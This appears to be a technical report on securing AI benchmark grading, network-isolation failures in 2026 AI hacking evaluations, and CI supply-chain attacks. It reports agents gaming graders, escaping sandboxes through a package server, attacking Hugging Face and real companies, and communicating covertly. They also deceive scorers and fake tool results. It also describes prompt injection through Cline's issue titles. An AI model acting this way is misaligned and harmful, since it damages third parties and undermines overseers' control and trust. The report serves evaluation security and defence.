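Both mistakes were simple. One conversion never tested the server that the agent had to set up. In the other, where the agent has to find winning chess moves, a comment in the Oracle's code gave the expected answer. Both the converting agent and the reviewing agent missed the comment. The Oracle's code is supposed to be safe to publish, but it is safe only if whoever writes it keeps every answer out. Houlamy and colleagues recommend that a person read each conversion before use, unless the benchmark goes through a similar attack campaign.

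In the three faked implementations, the agent's code took over the adapter and produced acceptable replies without implementing the requested feature. One task, for example, was to make a library reject certain dangerous inputs. The attacker left the library unchanged and replaced the adapter's function with one that recognised those inputs and reported a rejection. The Oracle cannot detect this because it checks only what the code returned.

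The campaign gave the attacker only one attempt per task at each level of knowledge and told it not to attack the container, the relay or the host. The attacker also had to stop and say so if it found no way to cheat, so the rejected attempts probably include some in which it gave up. The same model had also written and reviewed the conversions, so it may have overlooked the same things each time. A model from another company would have been a useful second attacker.

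The team also ran the attacker against the native graders. This time the safeguards stopped 264 of 360 attempts, so the results don't support a general conclusion. Of the 96 attempts that finished, 71 passed without solving the task. When SplitBench graded the same files, it rejected 55 of those 71 and passed the other 16. Most of the 55 relied on planted files, altered tests or control of the test program, all of which SplitBench was designed to stop.

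The 25% success rate with full knowledge is not comparable to the 63.1% that Zeng and colleagues found after their repairs. Their attacker could read the whole grader, including any expected answers in it, and all their tasks came from Terminal-Bench.

### Weak tests

Weak tests account for 47 of the 64 false passes. In these cases the grading worked exactly as intended, but the tests checked too little. Some examples from Terminal-Bench:

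- A task asks for the number of tokens in a dataset. The test checks only that the right number appears somewhere in the answer file, so one attacker wrote a file with every number below ten million.
- Two tasks ask for a program that draws a given picture. The test measures how similar the result is to the original, and the measure accepts an image of a single pixel.
- One task asks the agent to work out the hidden numbers inside a small neural network by sending it queries. The test loops over the rows of the answer in a way that an empty row satisfies, so the attacker handed in an empty row and sent no queries.

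Attacks of this kind worked on 34 of the 180 tasks. They succeeded on 29 of the 68 converted Terminal-Bench tasks (43%) but only 5 of the 112 DeepSWE tasks. The difference is probably due to the kind of work, since it is easier to check what a library function returns than whether an agent has repaired a damaged database or trained a model.

Human review does not reliably catch these problems. According to *Every Benchmark Is Broken*, people spent an average of three hours reviewing each Terminal-Bench 2.0 task, and the benchmark's makers had an AI agent try to cheat on every one. Zeng and colleagues still found a way to cheat on 47 of the 89 tasks, using models that could not see the tests.

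Blocking one way to cheat on a task often leaves others open. One audited task from another benchmark asked for a virtual display with three screen resolutions. Agents passed it with fake software packages, with a fake process of the right name, and with a fake command that printed the three resolutions. Blocking the fake packages would not have stopped the fake command.

Zeng and colleagues therefore alternated attacks and repairs. On a task from Astropy, the repaired grader ran its own tests but still used a comparison function from NumPy, a mathematics library that the agent's code could modify. The next attack disabled that function. Later attacks skipped tests or ended the test program early, and each led to another repair. After the last repair, Opus 5 failed in all three attempts to defeat the grader on this task, even though it could read the grading code. When the team instead collected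 attacks on the unrepaired grader and then repaired it once, the NumPy weakness remained and all three attempts succeeded.

Stricter tests can also reject honest work. Before accepting a repair, the team checked that known correct solutions still passed and that a new agent could still solve the task. When they skipped these checks, the share of honest attempts that passed fell from 91.2% to 71.2%.

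How well repairs work also depends on a benchmark's basic design. Wang and colleagues used BenchJack to repair benchmarks as well as attack them. On four benchmarks with sound designs, the share of exploitable tasks fell from nearly 100% to under 10%. But on SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench, BenchJack still found working attacks after a round of repairs. The researchers attribute this to design choices such as letting the agent share an environment with the grader.

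Another remedy is to examine how the agent worked as well as the result. The Terminal-Bench 2.0 leaderboard now requires a full record of every passing run and scores runs that exploited a loophole as zero, according to Terminal-Bench's *Leaderboard Integrity Update*. The benchmark in *sudo L7* (Heiner, Niebres and colleagues, 2026) goes further by using an AI grader that reads the session record, inspects and runs the code, and treats the test results as one piece of evidence. A grader like this would probably detect a one-pixel image.

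The sudo L7 grader, however, works in the agent's container, so it has to detect any tampering there. It is also less exact than a comparison with `"ace"`. When the team compared three other AI models with a software engineer, each agreed with the engineer on 85% to 86% of the individual criteria, about as often as two engineers agreed with each other. SplitBench also keeps records for reviewers, but they do not affect its verdict, because the agent writes much of the record and could mislead whoever reads it.

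### What SplitBench has to trust or leave out

DeepSWE tasks often come with hundreds or thousands of *regression tests*, which check that old features still work. Rewriting them by hand would have taken a lot of work, so in 87 of the 112 DeepSWE conversions, SplitBench accepts the test program's own report on them, although the agent's code can forge it. The tests for the new feature still go through the Oracle, so a forged report alone cannot pass the task. But an agent could add the feature correctly, break something else and hide the failure by forging the report.

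SplitBench cannot stop an agent from returning answers it remembers from training, and both benchmarks are public. Ruling this out requires keeping the test inputs unpublished. Where a test uses random inputs, SplitBench generates them from a seed that the evaluator keeps secret, so an agent can't prepare for them even if it knows the grading code.

SplitBench cannot grade speed, because the agent's code could fake a measurement taken inside the test environment. *Multi-step SWE* (Zeng, Liu and Lin, 2026) does grade speed, but one of its attackers made an encryption function appear 194 times faster by storing its outputs and returning them when the same inputs came up again. The reference solution was only 38 times faster. The grader now changes the inputs on every timed call.

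Finally, SplitBench trusts the people who write and run the tests. It checks an Oracle's code for mistakes but does not confine the Oracle, which runs on the host and decides the verdict. Keeping the grader out of the agent's reach therefore does not stop an Oracle's author from cheating.

### Would a stronger sandbox be enough?

Houlamy and colleagues argue that a stronger sandbox alone would not have prevented the known attacks on grading. A microVM would enforce the same boundary more reliably than a container, but these attacks never cross it. The Python side of `polyglot-c-py` replaces a file it has permission to replace, and would have the same permission in a microVM.

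They did not test this by running the native graders in microVMs, but the argument seems right about the strength of the boundary, though not about its location. In the experiment by Zeng and colleagues, moving the tests to a fresh container cut the success rate of uninformed attacks from 69.9% to 30.1%. The new container was no harder to break out of, so the improvement came from what the harness left behind in the old one.

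A stronger boundary does matter if the agent attacks the sandbox itself. SplitBench uses ordinary Docker containers, so an agent that exploits a flaw in the host's kernel could reach the Oracle and the expected answers. In July 2026, agents in an OpenAI evaluation escaped a container through a known kernel flaw. Houlamy and colleagues assume that the isolation holds, but they say microVMs could replace the containers without changing the rest of the design. That would be sensible for anyone testing models that are good at hacking.

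### Harbor's separate verifier and Rewardkit Worker

Evaluators who do not want to convert their tasks to SplitBench have more modest options, such as Harbor (2026), which introduced a separate sandbox for grading in May. The task author lists the files that the grader needs, and Harbor copies only those. According to *convert-separate-verifier*, Harbor's guide to switching tasks over, the older arrangement with the tests in the agent's container remained the default.

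The separate sandbox can have its own memory limit, and its image can already contain everything the tests need. But the agent's code still runs in the same sandbox as the tests and the expected answers.

In October 2026 Harbor added the Rewardkit Worker to deal with this problem. Harbor's *Reward Kit* is a package for writing graders, and the Worker lets a grader run the agent's code under a restricted user account. Houlamy and colleagues, whose own system competes with it, compare the two:

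| Design | Where the agent's code runs during grading | What protects the expected answers |
|---|---|---|
| Harbor, shared container | The agent's old container | Nothing, once the tests arrive |
| Harbor, separate verifier | A new container | Nothing, once the agent's code runs |
| Rewardkit Worker | The grader's container, under a restricted account | File permissions |
| SplitBench | A new container for each group of tests | They stay outside the container |

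The Worker relies on the container's image and kernel to enforce file permissions, and all tests in a task share one container. Each task author also decides whether to use the Worker and what to trust. If a grader accepts a submitted program's success signal without checking it, the program can still fake a pass.

Zeng, Liu and Lin use a similar arrangement, a separate container with a restricted account, which they adopted partly in response to failures. In an early version of one task, a background process changed the recorded score to a pass. In another, a submitted program read the expected outputs from the disk and passed 62 of 133 test cases. Restricted accounts and a protected channel for the score stopped both. File permissions can therefore work, but somebody has to find each gap, and there are fewer gaps to find when the answers are stored somewhere else entirely.

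The simpler designs are cheaper and may well be enough for a company checking its own agent's work. The case for SplitBench is stronger when a model is in training or a leaderboard position is at stake, because many attempts then amount to a search for whatever the grader accepts.

None of the stricter designs handles tasks in which the agent sets up a server and leaves it running. Harbor's separate sandbox receives files but no running processes, and SplitBench excludes such tasks. For now, evaluators usually have to test the server on a machine that the agent has controlled.

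## Network isolation failures in AI evaluations in 2026

In the summer of 2026, several AI developers found that agents in their evaluations had reached the internet and attacked real organisations. Houlamy and colleagues assume that an agent's code cannot break out of its sandbox.

At OpenAI, agents escaped their test environment through a package server they were allowed to use and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for publishing AI models and datasets. In tests run with Irregular, a contractor that evaluates models' hacking skills, the environments had an internet connection that the developers did not know about, so agents could get online without escaping.

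These evaluations measured how well models can hack, and the developers had switched off the filters that normally block such activity. An agent that fixes ordinary bugs has much less reason to attack anyone. But it often depends on a package server too, and its evaluators may also wrongly believe that a connection is closed.

### How OpenAI's agents reached Hugging Face

The agents were working on ExploitGym, a benchmark with 898 tasks. In each task, an agent gets a program with a known security flaw and must exploit the flaw to obtain a *flag*, a secret string that proves success.

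According to OpenAI's technical report, the evaluation was designed so that each agent worked in its own container without direct internet access. When an agent needed a library, it requested it from Artifactory, a JFrog package server that OpenAI ran inside its research network. Artifactory had internet access because it had to fetch packages from outside.

| Date (2026) | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 May | An agent in a training run left a note on Artifactory asking other agents for a missing file |
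| 26 May | Agents used a flaw in Artifactory to reach the internet |
| 26 June | Agents gained administrator rights on Artifactory |
| 27 June | A security alert led staff to an ExploitGym run, but the on-call team advised that it need not stop |
| 4–6 July | The agents' traffic brought Artifactory down. OpenAI discovered the break-in and rebuilt the server |
| 7 July | Hacking evaluations resumed |
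| 8 July | Agents reached the internet through the rebuilt server |
| 11–13 July | Agents broke into Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face disclosed the attack |
| 19–20 July | Another alert led OpenAI to stop ExploitGym and connect its agents to the attack |
| 21 July | OpenAI disclosed its role |

The rebuild closed only the routes that OpenAI knew about. On 6 July, three attempts to reach outside addresses through the new server failed, but another succeeded about 35 hours later. The flaws the agents used included ones that neither OpenAI nor JFrog had known about. Some made the server fetch addresses the agents chose, and others let agents raise their own permissions.

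On 9 July, an agent took control of the virtual machine around its container and tried to connect to the internet from there. OpenAI's network controls blocked the connection, so the agent went through Artifactory. A stronger sandbox, such as a microVM, would not have closed that route if the agent could still use the Artifactory server.

Once online, agents found login credentials that Hugging Face users had accidentally exposed. They used these together with flaws in how Hugging Face processes uploaded datasets to run their own commands on 41 of its production workers. They also downloaded four private code repositories. They went from access to one worker to administrator rights on several groups of machines in less than 13 hours.

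After making the connection on 20 July, OpenAI removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created and cut the research containers off from outside networks. It later removed Artifactory from that environment. On 25 July it stopped all training and use of the research model behind most of the attack.

### The scale of the attack and its purpose

OpenAI invited two researchers from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, to examine what the agents did. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents. About 1,200 of them found a way to communicate through Artifactory and sent more than 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July. About 700 took part in the attack on Hugging Face. Roughly 95% of the agents involved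 ran on an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to work with other agents. The rest ran on the publicly available GPT-5.6 Sol.

Many of these agents were working on tasks that may have been impossible. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed in their messages came from those 198.

OpenAI's report describes the agents as searching Hugging Face for solutions to the tasks, while METR concludes that they were mainly trying to learn how the scorer worked so that they could fool it. METR's explanation fits the timing better, because the agents already had a way to calculate flags two days before the attack began.

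METR's account has limits. The investigators spent six days at OpenAI, which set the dates they could examine and could remove confidential details from their report. METR took no payment but used about $400,000 of free access to OpenAI's models. Because the roughly 1,300 transcripts were so long, METR used GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the attack, to do much of the reading. METR found errors in the model's analysis and could not rule out that some were deliberate. The message count comes fairly directly from server records, so it is more reliable than the conclusions about the agents' motives.

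### How a shared server made the runs dependent

The agents exchanged messages without exploiting a flaw. Their permissions for installing packages also let them create folders on Artifactory, and they wrote the messages in the folder names. Even before that, an agent could see which packages others had requested, because they all shared a cache.

This undermined the evaluation's validity as well as its security. ExploitGym is supposed to measure what one agent can do with one task, but a run's result could now depend on what other agents had discovered.

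Within hours, the agents had worked out how to calculate the flag for any task without exploiting anything, and had shared the method. OpenAI's scorer checked only the flag, so a calculated one would have passed. But the agents had read the paper on ExploitGym and believed a second check would examine how they got the flag, which is why many of them worked on ways to deceive the scorer. METR did not establish how many submitted a calculated flag, so the effect on the scores is unclear.

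Sharing information could also lower an agent's score. Some agents agreed to risky experiments that might ruin their own run but would produce information for the others, and in several cases the run crashed or ended early. An evaluator who saw only the failed task would attribute the failure to poor hacking ability.

Agents also made the records less reliable by faking tool results in at least 96 of the transcripts. The fakes METR found were small, obvious tests, but more careful fakes would have been harder to spot.

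Dependence also makes the usual margins of error too small. If $n$ runs each pass with probability $p$, and the results of any two runs have a correlation of $\rho$, the standard error of the score is

$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}\,\bigl[1+(n-1)\rho\bigr]}.$$

If 1,200 runs each have a 60% chance of passing and are independent, the standard error of the pass rate is 1.4 percentage points. A correlation of only 0.01 between any two runs raises it to 5.1 points, and the 1,200 runs then give about as much information as 92 independent ones. The real correlation in OpenAI's runs is unknown. If agents copied each other's flags, the average itself would be wrong, and a wider margin of error would not correct it.

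Deleting each container after its run did not remove the agents' messages, because they were stored on the server. Rebuilding the server erased them, but OpenAI had trained the research model while agents were already exchanging messages, and agents running that model soon found a new way to communicate. On 19 July, agents running a different model found keys and code that earlier agents had left in the cache and used them to regain administrator rights.

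The server could also have supplied runs with an altered test environment. One agent made Artifactory store an image of the agent's choosing under the name of a trusted image from CyberGym, another hacking benchmark. OpenAI found no evidence that any run used the substitute. Requesting images by digest should protect against such substitutions.

### The open connection in Irregular's tests

After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic searched its own records for similar cases. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 runs in which Claude could have reached the internet. In six of them, Claude broke into the systems of a total of three real organisations.

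Claude had to find a flag on another machine. Its prompt described the environment as a simulation without internet access, but the connection was open because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular. When Claude came across real systems, it mostly took them for part of the exercise.

Four of the six runs used Claude Opus 4.7. The fictional company it had to attack shared its name with a real website's domain. When Claude had trouble reaching the simulated company, it attacked the real one and got into a database with several hundred rows of production data. In all four runs it eventually recognised that the system was real but did not stop.

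Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public registry for Python software. The package was online for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems, including one belonging to a security company. Claude used that company's credentials to get further into its systems. Early in the run, Claude had reasoned that publishing the package would be wrong if the internet were real, but it then convinced itself that it was in a simulation, partly because the year on the machines was 2026.

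An internal test model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped once it concluded that the company was real. Anthropic says newer models may respond better, since this was the newest of the three, but that it would need more tests to be confident. The comparison is weak because the three models faced different scenarios.

Other developers had used the same tests. On 29 July, Irregular told OpenAI that OpenAI's models had also reached the internet from an environment described to them as offline. OpenAI said in a statement on outside evaluations that a model had exploited a basic flaw in a real website whose domain matched the fictional target's name (OpenAI, 2026). Meta reported a similar case in August, saying that a model had exploited "a security vulnerability in a third-party service" (quoted in Cyber Daily's *O for a muse of fire*, 2026). Simplify,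 a job-listing site, also names Google, but this is much weaker evidence than a company's own statement.

Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* traces the problem to a single evaluation scenario. This is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's account, which attributes each of the three incidents to a different scenario. Irregular may mean only the incident involving the company name, which it discusses in most detail. The Record, a security news site, quotes Woodward, who objects that Irregular gives no dates and no way for outsiders to verify its improvements.

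Irregular says such incidents occurred in fewer than one in 10,000 of its advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of steps. At that rate, they would have had little effect on average scores, but the individual results are still invalid because attacking a real website was not the task.

### Internet access on purpose

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, had a related problem in July in an evaluation that deliberately allowed internet access. Agents had to break into simulated networks, and AISI wanted them to be able to download tools as a human attacker would. The prompt listed the networks the agents could attack and some systems that were off limits, but it did not explain what they could do on the open internet.

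AISI identified 19 events in which agents went beyond the scope of the test. According to OpenAI's statement, two involved GPT-5.6 Sol and the others involved another developer's models. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) confirms that Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions in AISI's testing. In one of the two OpenAI cases, the agent used an access token that the other developer's agent had left in public. Internet access can therefore let one run affect another, as a shared package server can, even when the agents come from competing companies.

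### How to test a boundary before a run

Missing network isolation is easy to detect. Before the agent starts, a script in the same environment can try to contact a few outside addresses that the evaluator controls. If any attempt succeeds, the run should not start. Anthropic says that carefully checking every route to the internet could have helped prevent its incidents.

Checking for open network connections with a script is much more reliable than looking for bad behaviour in finished runs. If one run in 10,000 goes wrong, a reviewer who reads 1,000 randomly chosen transcripts has less than a 10% chance of seeing one. The open connection was there before any model misused it, so a script could have found it earlier.

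The test script has to use the same image, network settings and permissions as the agent, since another machine may be subject to different network rules. It also has to run again whenever the settings change. Evaluators who use fictional companies should check the companies' names against real domains. Irregular checked when it designed the scenario but missed the match. It now recommends checking before each run, because people keep registering new domains.

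OpenAI's evaluation would have passed the simple connection test because its network controls blocked direct connections. To test a boundary like this one, an evaluator has to list every service the agent can reach, then find out what each of those services can reach. Requesting an outside address through Artifactory would have exposed an obvious opening, but not an undiscovered flaw. Finding such a flaw requires people or AI models to attack the service before the evaluation begins. OpenAI is developing tools that use its own models for this, though a failed attack cannot prove that no flaw exists.

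The shared messages would have been easier to discover. An evaluator can start two runs, have one leave a harmless marker wherever it has write permission, and check whether the other can read it. This test does not require finding an unknown flaw, because the agents used ordinary permissions to share messages.

Network tests do not cover mistakes in the container itself. The UK AI Security Institute's SandboxEscapeBench tests whether agents can escape containers with such weaknesses, including misconfigured ones.

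### Defences and their costs

Narrowing the package service would probably be the most useful change. Evaluators can put all the necessary libraries in the image, or offer a fixed collection of packages on a server with no route to the internet. An agent that takes over such a server gains much less than OpenAI's agents did.

If the network is closed, someone has to predict which libraries agents will need, and an agent may fail an otherwise solvable task because one is missing. Missing tools can also encourage the behaviour that the restriction is meant to prevent. OpenAI found that its models probed their surroundings more in training when the tools or internet access they expected were unavailable. Closing the network therefore makes it more important to remove impossible tasks. These are difficult to identify, because a task that no model has solved may just be very hard. OpenAI's models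 never solved 22% of the tasks in ExploitGym, which estimates that 30–40% of its target programs cannot be exploited in the intended way.

Taking a hacking evaluation offline also makes it less realistic. Irregular argues that controlled internet access is sometimes essential because real attackers use the internet. This argument is reasonable for some tests, but it applies only when the evaluator has chosen to allow access and can supervise it.

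Separate runs should not share anything they can write to. Making a cache read-only for agents is not enough if the server still saves a copy of whatever they request, because other agents may be able to see those copies. The evaluator has to fill the cache beforehand or give each run its own. With tens of thousands of runs at once, a separate server for each would be expensive, so a shared cache that never changes during the evaluation is usually the better choice.

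Each run should also have its own credentials, which expire when it ends. Many of OpenAI's research containers had used the same login for Artifactory, and agents exploited a flaw to gain administrator rights with it. Separate credentials let operators identify a single run and cut it off, but operators must issue and cancel thousands of them. They would not have been enough here, because agents were exchanging messages again two days after OpenAI rebuilt the server and removed the shared login.

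Clearer instructions take almost no effort to add. Anthropic thinks a prompt explaining which systems were in scope would probably have kept Claude off the internet. In preliminary experiments, OpenAI found that the prompt and harness from its public products could reduce attacks on its infrastructure more than a hundredfold. But ExploitGym's instructions already required agents to use only the intended flaw, and many agents ignored them. Changing the prompt and harness can also change the ability the evaluator is trying to measure.

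Monitoring is harder in a hacking evaluation than elsewhere because the agents are supposed to behave like attackers. Irregular says existing tools also flag most legitimate activity. Detecting connections to unexpected places is easier than judging each command. AISI discovered its incident through unusual data transfers and contained it within about an hour. OpenAI's alert on 19 July came at 12:03, and its staff began stopping the ExploitGym runs at 17:37.

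OpenAI is also expanding its use of models that monitor agents' reasoning and actions. The company estimates that its current system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the attack on Hugging Face, but it made that estimate knowing what to look for. An earlier alert might not have changed much, since staff had traced suspicious activity to ExploitGym on 27 June, two weeks before the attack, and let the run continue.

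Evaluators therefore need to decide in advance who can stop a run and what evidence justifies stopping it. Under OpenAI's new procedure, staff are expected to pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false. OpenAI is also building a way to stop every run of a particular evaluation or agent at once. False alarms will sometimes interrupt expensive runs that were working properly. Long runs are the most likely to be interrupted, so leaving interrupted runs out of the results could bias the score towards tasks that agents finish quickly.

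## Fresh runners with altered inputs: the tj-actions and Cline compromises

A validation environment can also be compromised without an agent escaping from it. A new runner starts nearly empty and fetches most of what it needs, including the project's code, its libraries and the ready-made steps in its workflow. If somebody has altered one of these, the runner will execute the altered version just as it would have executed the original.

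In March 2025, attackers altered a ready-made CI step called tj-actions/changed-files, which then exposed secrets from at least two hundred projects. In February 2026, somebody published an unauthorised version of the coding agent Cline, probably with a key stolen through a cache shared by several of its CI jobs.

### Tags that moved

GitHub calls a ready-made workflow step an *action*. The changed-files action lists the files that a commit or pull request changed. Projects use the list to decide, for example, which tests to run.

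A workflow usually refers to an action by a version tag, such as `v35`, and anyone with write access to the action's repository can normally move that tag to different code.

Esler (2025) reports in *tj-action/changed-files GitHub action was compromised* that at 16:57 UTC on 14 March 2025, an attacker pointed all 361 tags of changed-files to malicious code. Workflows that used these tags fetched that code on their next run, even though the workflows themselves had not changed. The GitHub Advisory Database's *GHSA-mrrh-fwg8-r2c3* (2025) explains that the code read secrets from the runner's memory and printed them in the job's log with a simple encoding. On public projects, anyone could read the log and decode the secrets. Deleting the runner did not remove them, because GitHub keeps a job's log after the machine is gone.

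The exposed secrets included access keys, private encryption keys, GitHub tokens and tokens for the JavaScript registry npm, according to *Supply Chain Compromise of Third-Party tj-actions/changed-files* (2025), an alert from the US cybersecurity agency CISA.

StepSecurity, a company that monitors CI jobs, discovered the attack when its software flagged an unexpected outgoing connection. The malicious code was downloading a second script from a GitHub address used for sharing snippets. A strict egress allowlist could have blocked the download, but one that allowed all GitHub addresses might not have. The code leaked the stolen secrets by writing them to the log, which required no outgoing connection. StepSecurity found no evidence that it also sent them to an outside server.

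GitHub took the action down the next day and restored a clean version that evening. It told The Record, in *GitHub restores code following malicious changes to tj-actions tool*, that it had no evidence of a break-in to its own systems.

The attackers went after secrets, but the same access would have let them change test results. If a project runs only the tests for changed files, and the altered action reported that nothing had changed, the workflow would skip those tests and a faulty patch could pass. Nobody reported such a case, but it would have been harder to notice than secrets in a log.

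### How the attackers got write access

The attackers had a personal access token, a long-lived key, for a bot account that helped maintain the project. Security Affairs' *GitHub Action tj-actions/changed-files was compromised in supply chain attack* quotes the project as saying it had stored the token as a GitHub Actions secret. At first nobody knew how the attackers had obtained the token.

Adnan Khan, a security researcher, suggested that it had leaked through another altered action. Gil, Hahami and colleagues, in *GitHub Actions Supply Chain Attack*, confirmed this and later traced the attack further back. They work for Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks. Their account runs as follows:

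1. From November 2024, the attackers exploited a workflow of SpotBugs, a tool that searches code for bugs. This eventually gave them access to reviewdog, a project that publishes actions for automated code review.
2. On 11 March 2025, they moved the `v1` tag of reviewdog's `action-setup` to malicious code. They moved it back less than two hours later.
3. The changed-files project used another of its own actions, `eslint-changed-files`, in its CI. That action loaded `action-setup`, so the project's runner ran the malicious code and leaked the bot's token.
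4. With that token, the attackers could alter changed-files itself.

A moved tag therefore compromised the maintainers of changed-files three days before the same kind of attack reached their users. CISA writes only that the reviewdog compromise "potentially enabled" the later one, probably because it added that wording on 19 March, before Unit 42 published its analysis.

The mass attack may not have been the original plan. Unit 42's *GitHub Actions Supply Chain Attack*, an earlier edition of the same analysis, describes an attempt on the cryptocurrency company Coinbase shortly beforehand. At 15:10 UTC on 14 March, a Coinbase project for AI agents ran a malicious version of changed-files and leaked a token with write access. A maintainer removed the workflow at 16:37, and 20 minutes later the attackers moved all the tags. Coinbase told Unit 42 that the attack had done no damage.

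The maintainers had little chance of spotting the moved tags in GitHub's audit log, which does not record tag changes for organisations on the free plan. They have since revoked the token, reduced permissions and, according to SC Media, decided to stop using personal access tokens in any tj-actions project.

### How many projects leaked secrets

GitHub's advisory says more than 23,000 repositories used the action. Only those that ran the altered code were at risk, and most didn't run the action during the attack, so SC Media was wrong to write that all of them had leaked secrets. Endor Labs and GitGuardian, which searches public code for leaked secrets, both looked for actual leaks. Daily Security Review's *GitHub Supply Chain Attack Exposes Secrets in 218 Repositories* reports Endor Labs' results, and GitGuardian published its own.

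| | Endor Labs | GitGuardian |
|---|---|---|
| Repositories examined | 5,416 | About 14,000 |
| Ran the action during the attack | 614 repositories | 1,104 workflow runs |
| Leaked secrets or showed signs of the attack | 218 repositories | 276 workflow runs |

These figures are probably too low. GitGuardian could read only public logs, and the owners of 237 repositories had already deleted theirs, as security companies advised. Even so, the number of projects that leaked anything seems to be in the hundreds, not the tens of thousands.

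GitGuardian found 603 exposed secrets. Of these, 466 (77%) were GitHub's temporary job tokens, which normally expire with the job. The others included cloud keys and personal access tokens. When GitGuardian tested the secrets, it could confirm only 1% as still valid, but an attacker who collected them sooner could have used more.

Only about 11% of the repositories that Endor Labs examined ran the action while the malicious tags were in place. Many of the others would have run it eventually, so the damage would have been worse if the tags had stayed in place longer.

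### What pinning would have prevented

Moving the tags would not have affected a project that had pinned changed-files to the full hash of a commit from before the attack. Endor Labs found that pins had protected some of the repositories that ran the action, but only 30% of the workflow changes GitGuardian examined used a pinned commit.

Pinning an action to a commit does not pin the other actions it loads. Even if the changed-files project had pinned `eslint-changed-files` to a commit, that commit would still have loaded `action-setup` through the movable tag `v1`, and the token would still have leaked. Pinning an action also does not pin any programs it downloads while it runs.

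A hash also does not show who wrote the code. GitHub lets people copy a public project into a *fork*, and a commit from a fork can be fetched through the original project's name. The attackers used this to prepare malicious code for reviewdog without leaving an obvious trace in its branches. Anyone who pins a commit should therefore check that it belongs to the project's own history.

Pins need updates too, and an update made during the attack could have pinned the malicious commit. Many projects leave dependency updates to a bot such as Renovate. The tj-actions attackers disguised their commit as Renovate's work and added it to a genuine Renovate pull request that the project merged automatically.

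GitHub closed the gap for actions that load other actions on 28 October 2026, when workflow lockfiles became available (GitHub, 2026). A lockfile records an exact commit for every action in a workflow, including those that other actions load. For workflows with a lockfile, GitHub runs the recorded commits even if the tags move, and refuses dependencies that the lockfile does not list. Administrators can make lockfiles compulsory. If the changed-files project had used one before 11 March, the moved reviewdog tag would not have reached its CI.

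van Kemenade (2026), in *Lock your GitHub Actions*, shows the change on a small workflow that checks code. The workflow had named two actions by their full hashes. GitHub's tool replaced these with readable tags such as `v7.0.1` and wrote the commits to the lockfile. The workflow still requests `ubuntu-latest`, however, so its runner can change even though its actions cannot.

When GitHub (2026) released a preview of the feature on 14 October, it warned that locking does not show whether a dependency is safe. A project that creates its lockfile while a tag points to malicious code will keep running that code until somebody updates the file.

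### A cache shared between unequal jobs

Cline is an open-source coding agent available as a code editor extension or a command-line program. The weak point in its compromise was the project's own cache, so pinning actions would not have protected it.

On 21 December 2025, Cline's maintainers added a workflow in which Anthropic's Claude read and responded to new issues. Anyone with a GitHub account could open an issue, and Claude could run shell commands, so a stranger could run commands on the runner by putting a prompt injection in an issue's title. *Post-mortem*, Cline's own account, acknowledges that this amounted to giving every GitHub user a shell on the runner (Rizwan, 2026).

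The maintainers had restricted what the job could do directly. Each job ran in an ephemeral environment, and its GitHub token could write to issues and read the code but not change it. The publishing keys were in other jobs.

One of those jobs published a test version of Cline every night. To save time, it restored its libraries from GitHub's cache. Both jobs ran on the default branch, where GitHub lets jobs read and write the same cache even if their workflows include no caching step.

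Khan, who had also provided the lead in the tj-actions case, noticed the connection. In *Clinejection*, published under the name adnanthekhan, he explains that code in the issue job could plant altered files in the cache. The nightly job would later restore them on its own new runner, where they could run alongside the publishing keys. The two runners didn't need to exist at the same time or be connected to each other.

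Two safeguards were weaker than they looked. GitHub does not let a job overwrite a cache entry, but it deletes old entries to save space, and a November 2025 change to that process made it much easier to replace a genuine entry with an altered one. The nightly job also requested each entry by a name that included a fingerprint of the project's lockfile. According to a comment in the workflow, the job would reuse the libraries only if the lockfile matched exactly. But the fingerprint covered the list of libraries and not the cached files, so an altered entry could have the right name.

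The job then reinstalled the locked versions with `npm ci`. This did not solve the problem, because restoring an altered cache entry could also change files on the runner outside the project's libraries.

The maintainers had not really separated the nightly version from ordinary releases either. The two main stores for editor extensions tie publishing keys to the publisher, so the key for the nightly extension could also publish the ordinary one. On npm, both versions of the command-line program belonged to the same package.

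Khan tested only the first step himself. He used a copy of the repository and his own key for Claude, and the model ran the planted code every time. He based his account of the remaining steps on Cline's workflows, GitHub's documented behaviour and his earlier work on caches.

### The unauthorised release

Khan reported the flaw to Cline on 1 January 2026 and followed up several times, but got no useful answer. He published it on 9 February. Within 30 minutes Cline removed the vulnerable workflows and started to replace its publishing keys.

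Cline replaced the keys for the extension stores, but for npm, staff deleted the wrong token and left the exposed one active. They checked a page that lists an organisation's npm tokens and saw none, but that page did not include the exposed token. On 10 February, someone anonymously told Khan that they had working keys for Cline. He passed the warning on, and Cline replied the next day that it had revoked every old token.

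On 17 February, at 3:26 a.m. Pacific time, somebody used the remaining token to publish version 2.3.0 of the command-line program. The only change from the previous version was an added script that installed OpenClaw, a legitimate open-source project, on the user's computer. Cline released a clean version about eight hours later, at 11:23 a.m. StepSecurity estimated roughly 4,000 downloads, according to Briefly's *Cline CLI 2.3.0 Supply Chain Attack Installed OpenClaw on Developer Systems*. The editor extensions were not involved.

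The script ran on people's computers without their consent, and the same token could have published something harmful. Rizwan calls the addition benign, which is fair only as a description of OpenClaw.

Somebody used Cline's npm token without permission. They may have got it through the issue workflow, an explanation that fits the known facts well but is still partly an inference. Khan found nightly jobs between 31 January and 3 February that had failed in an unusual way, which suggests that somebody had altered the cache. He considers the issue workflow the most obvious way in but describes the starting point as unclear, and he only presumes that the same person later published version 2.3.0. Rizwan describes how the flaw could expose the keys but gives no record tracing the token from the issue job to whoever used it. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1680* likewise describes the actor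 as having "reportedly" exploited the workflow.

Cline also compared every npm package from the original exposure window with the source code, file by file, and matched every extension release to an authorised CI run. It found no other unauthorised version.

### Names that do not identify content

In both cases, a job requested something by a name and received different content under the same name.

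| | tj-actions | Cline |
|---|---|---|
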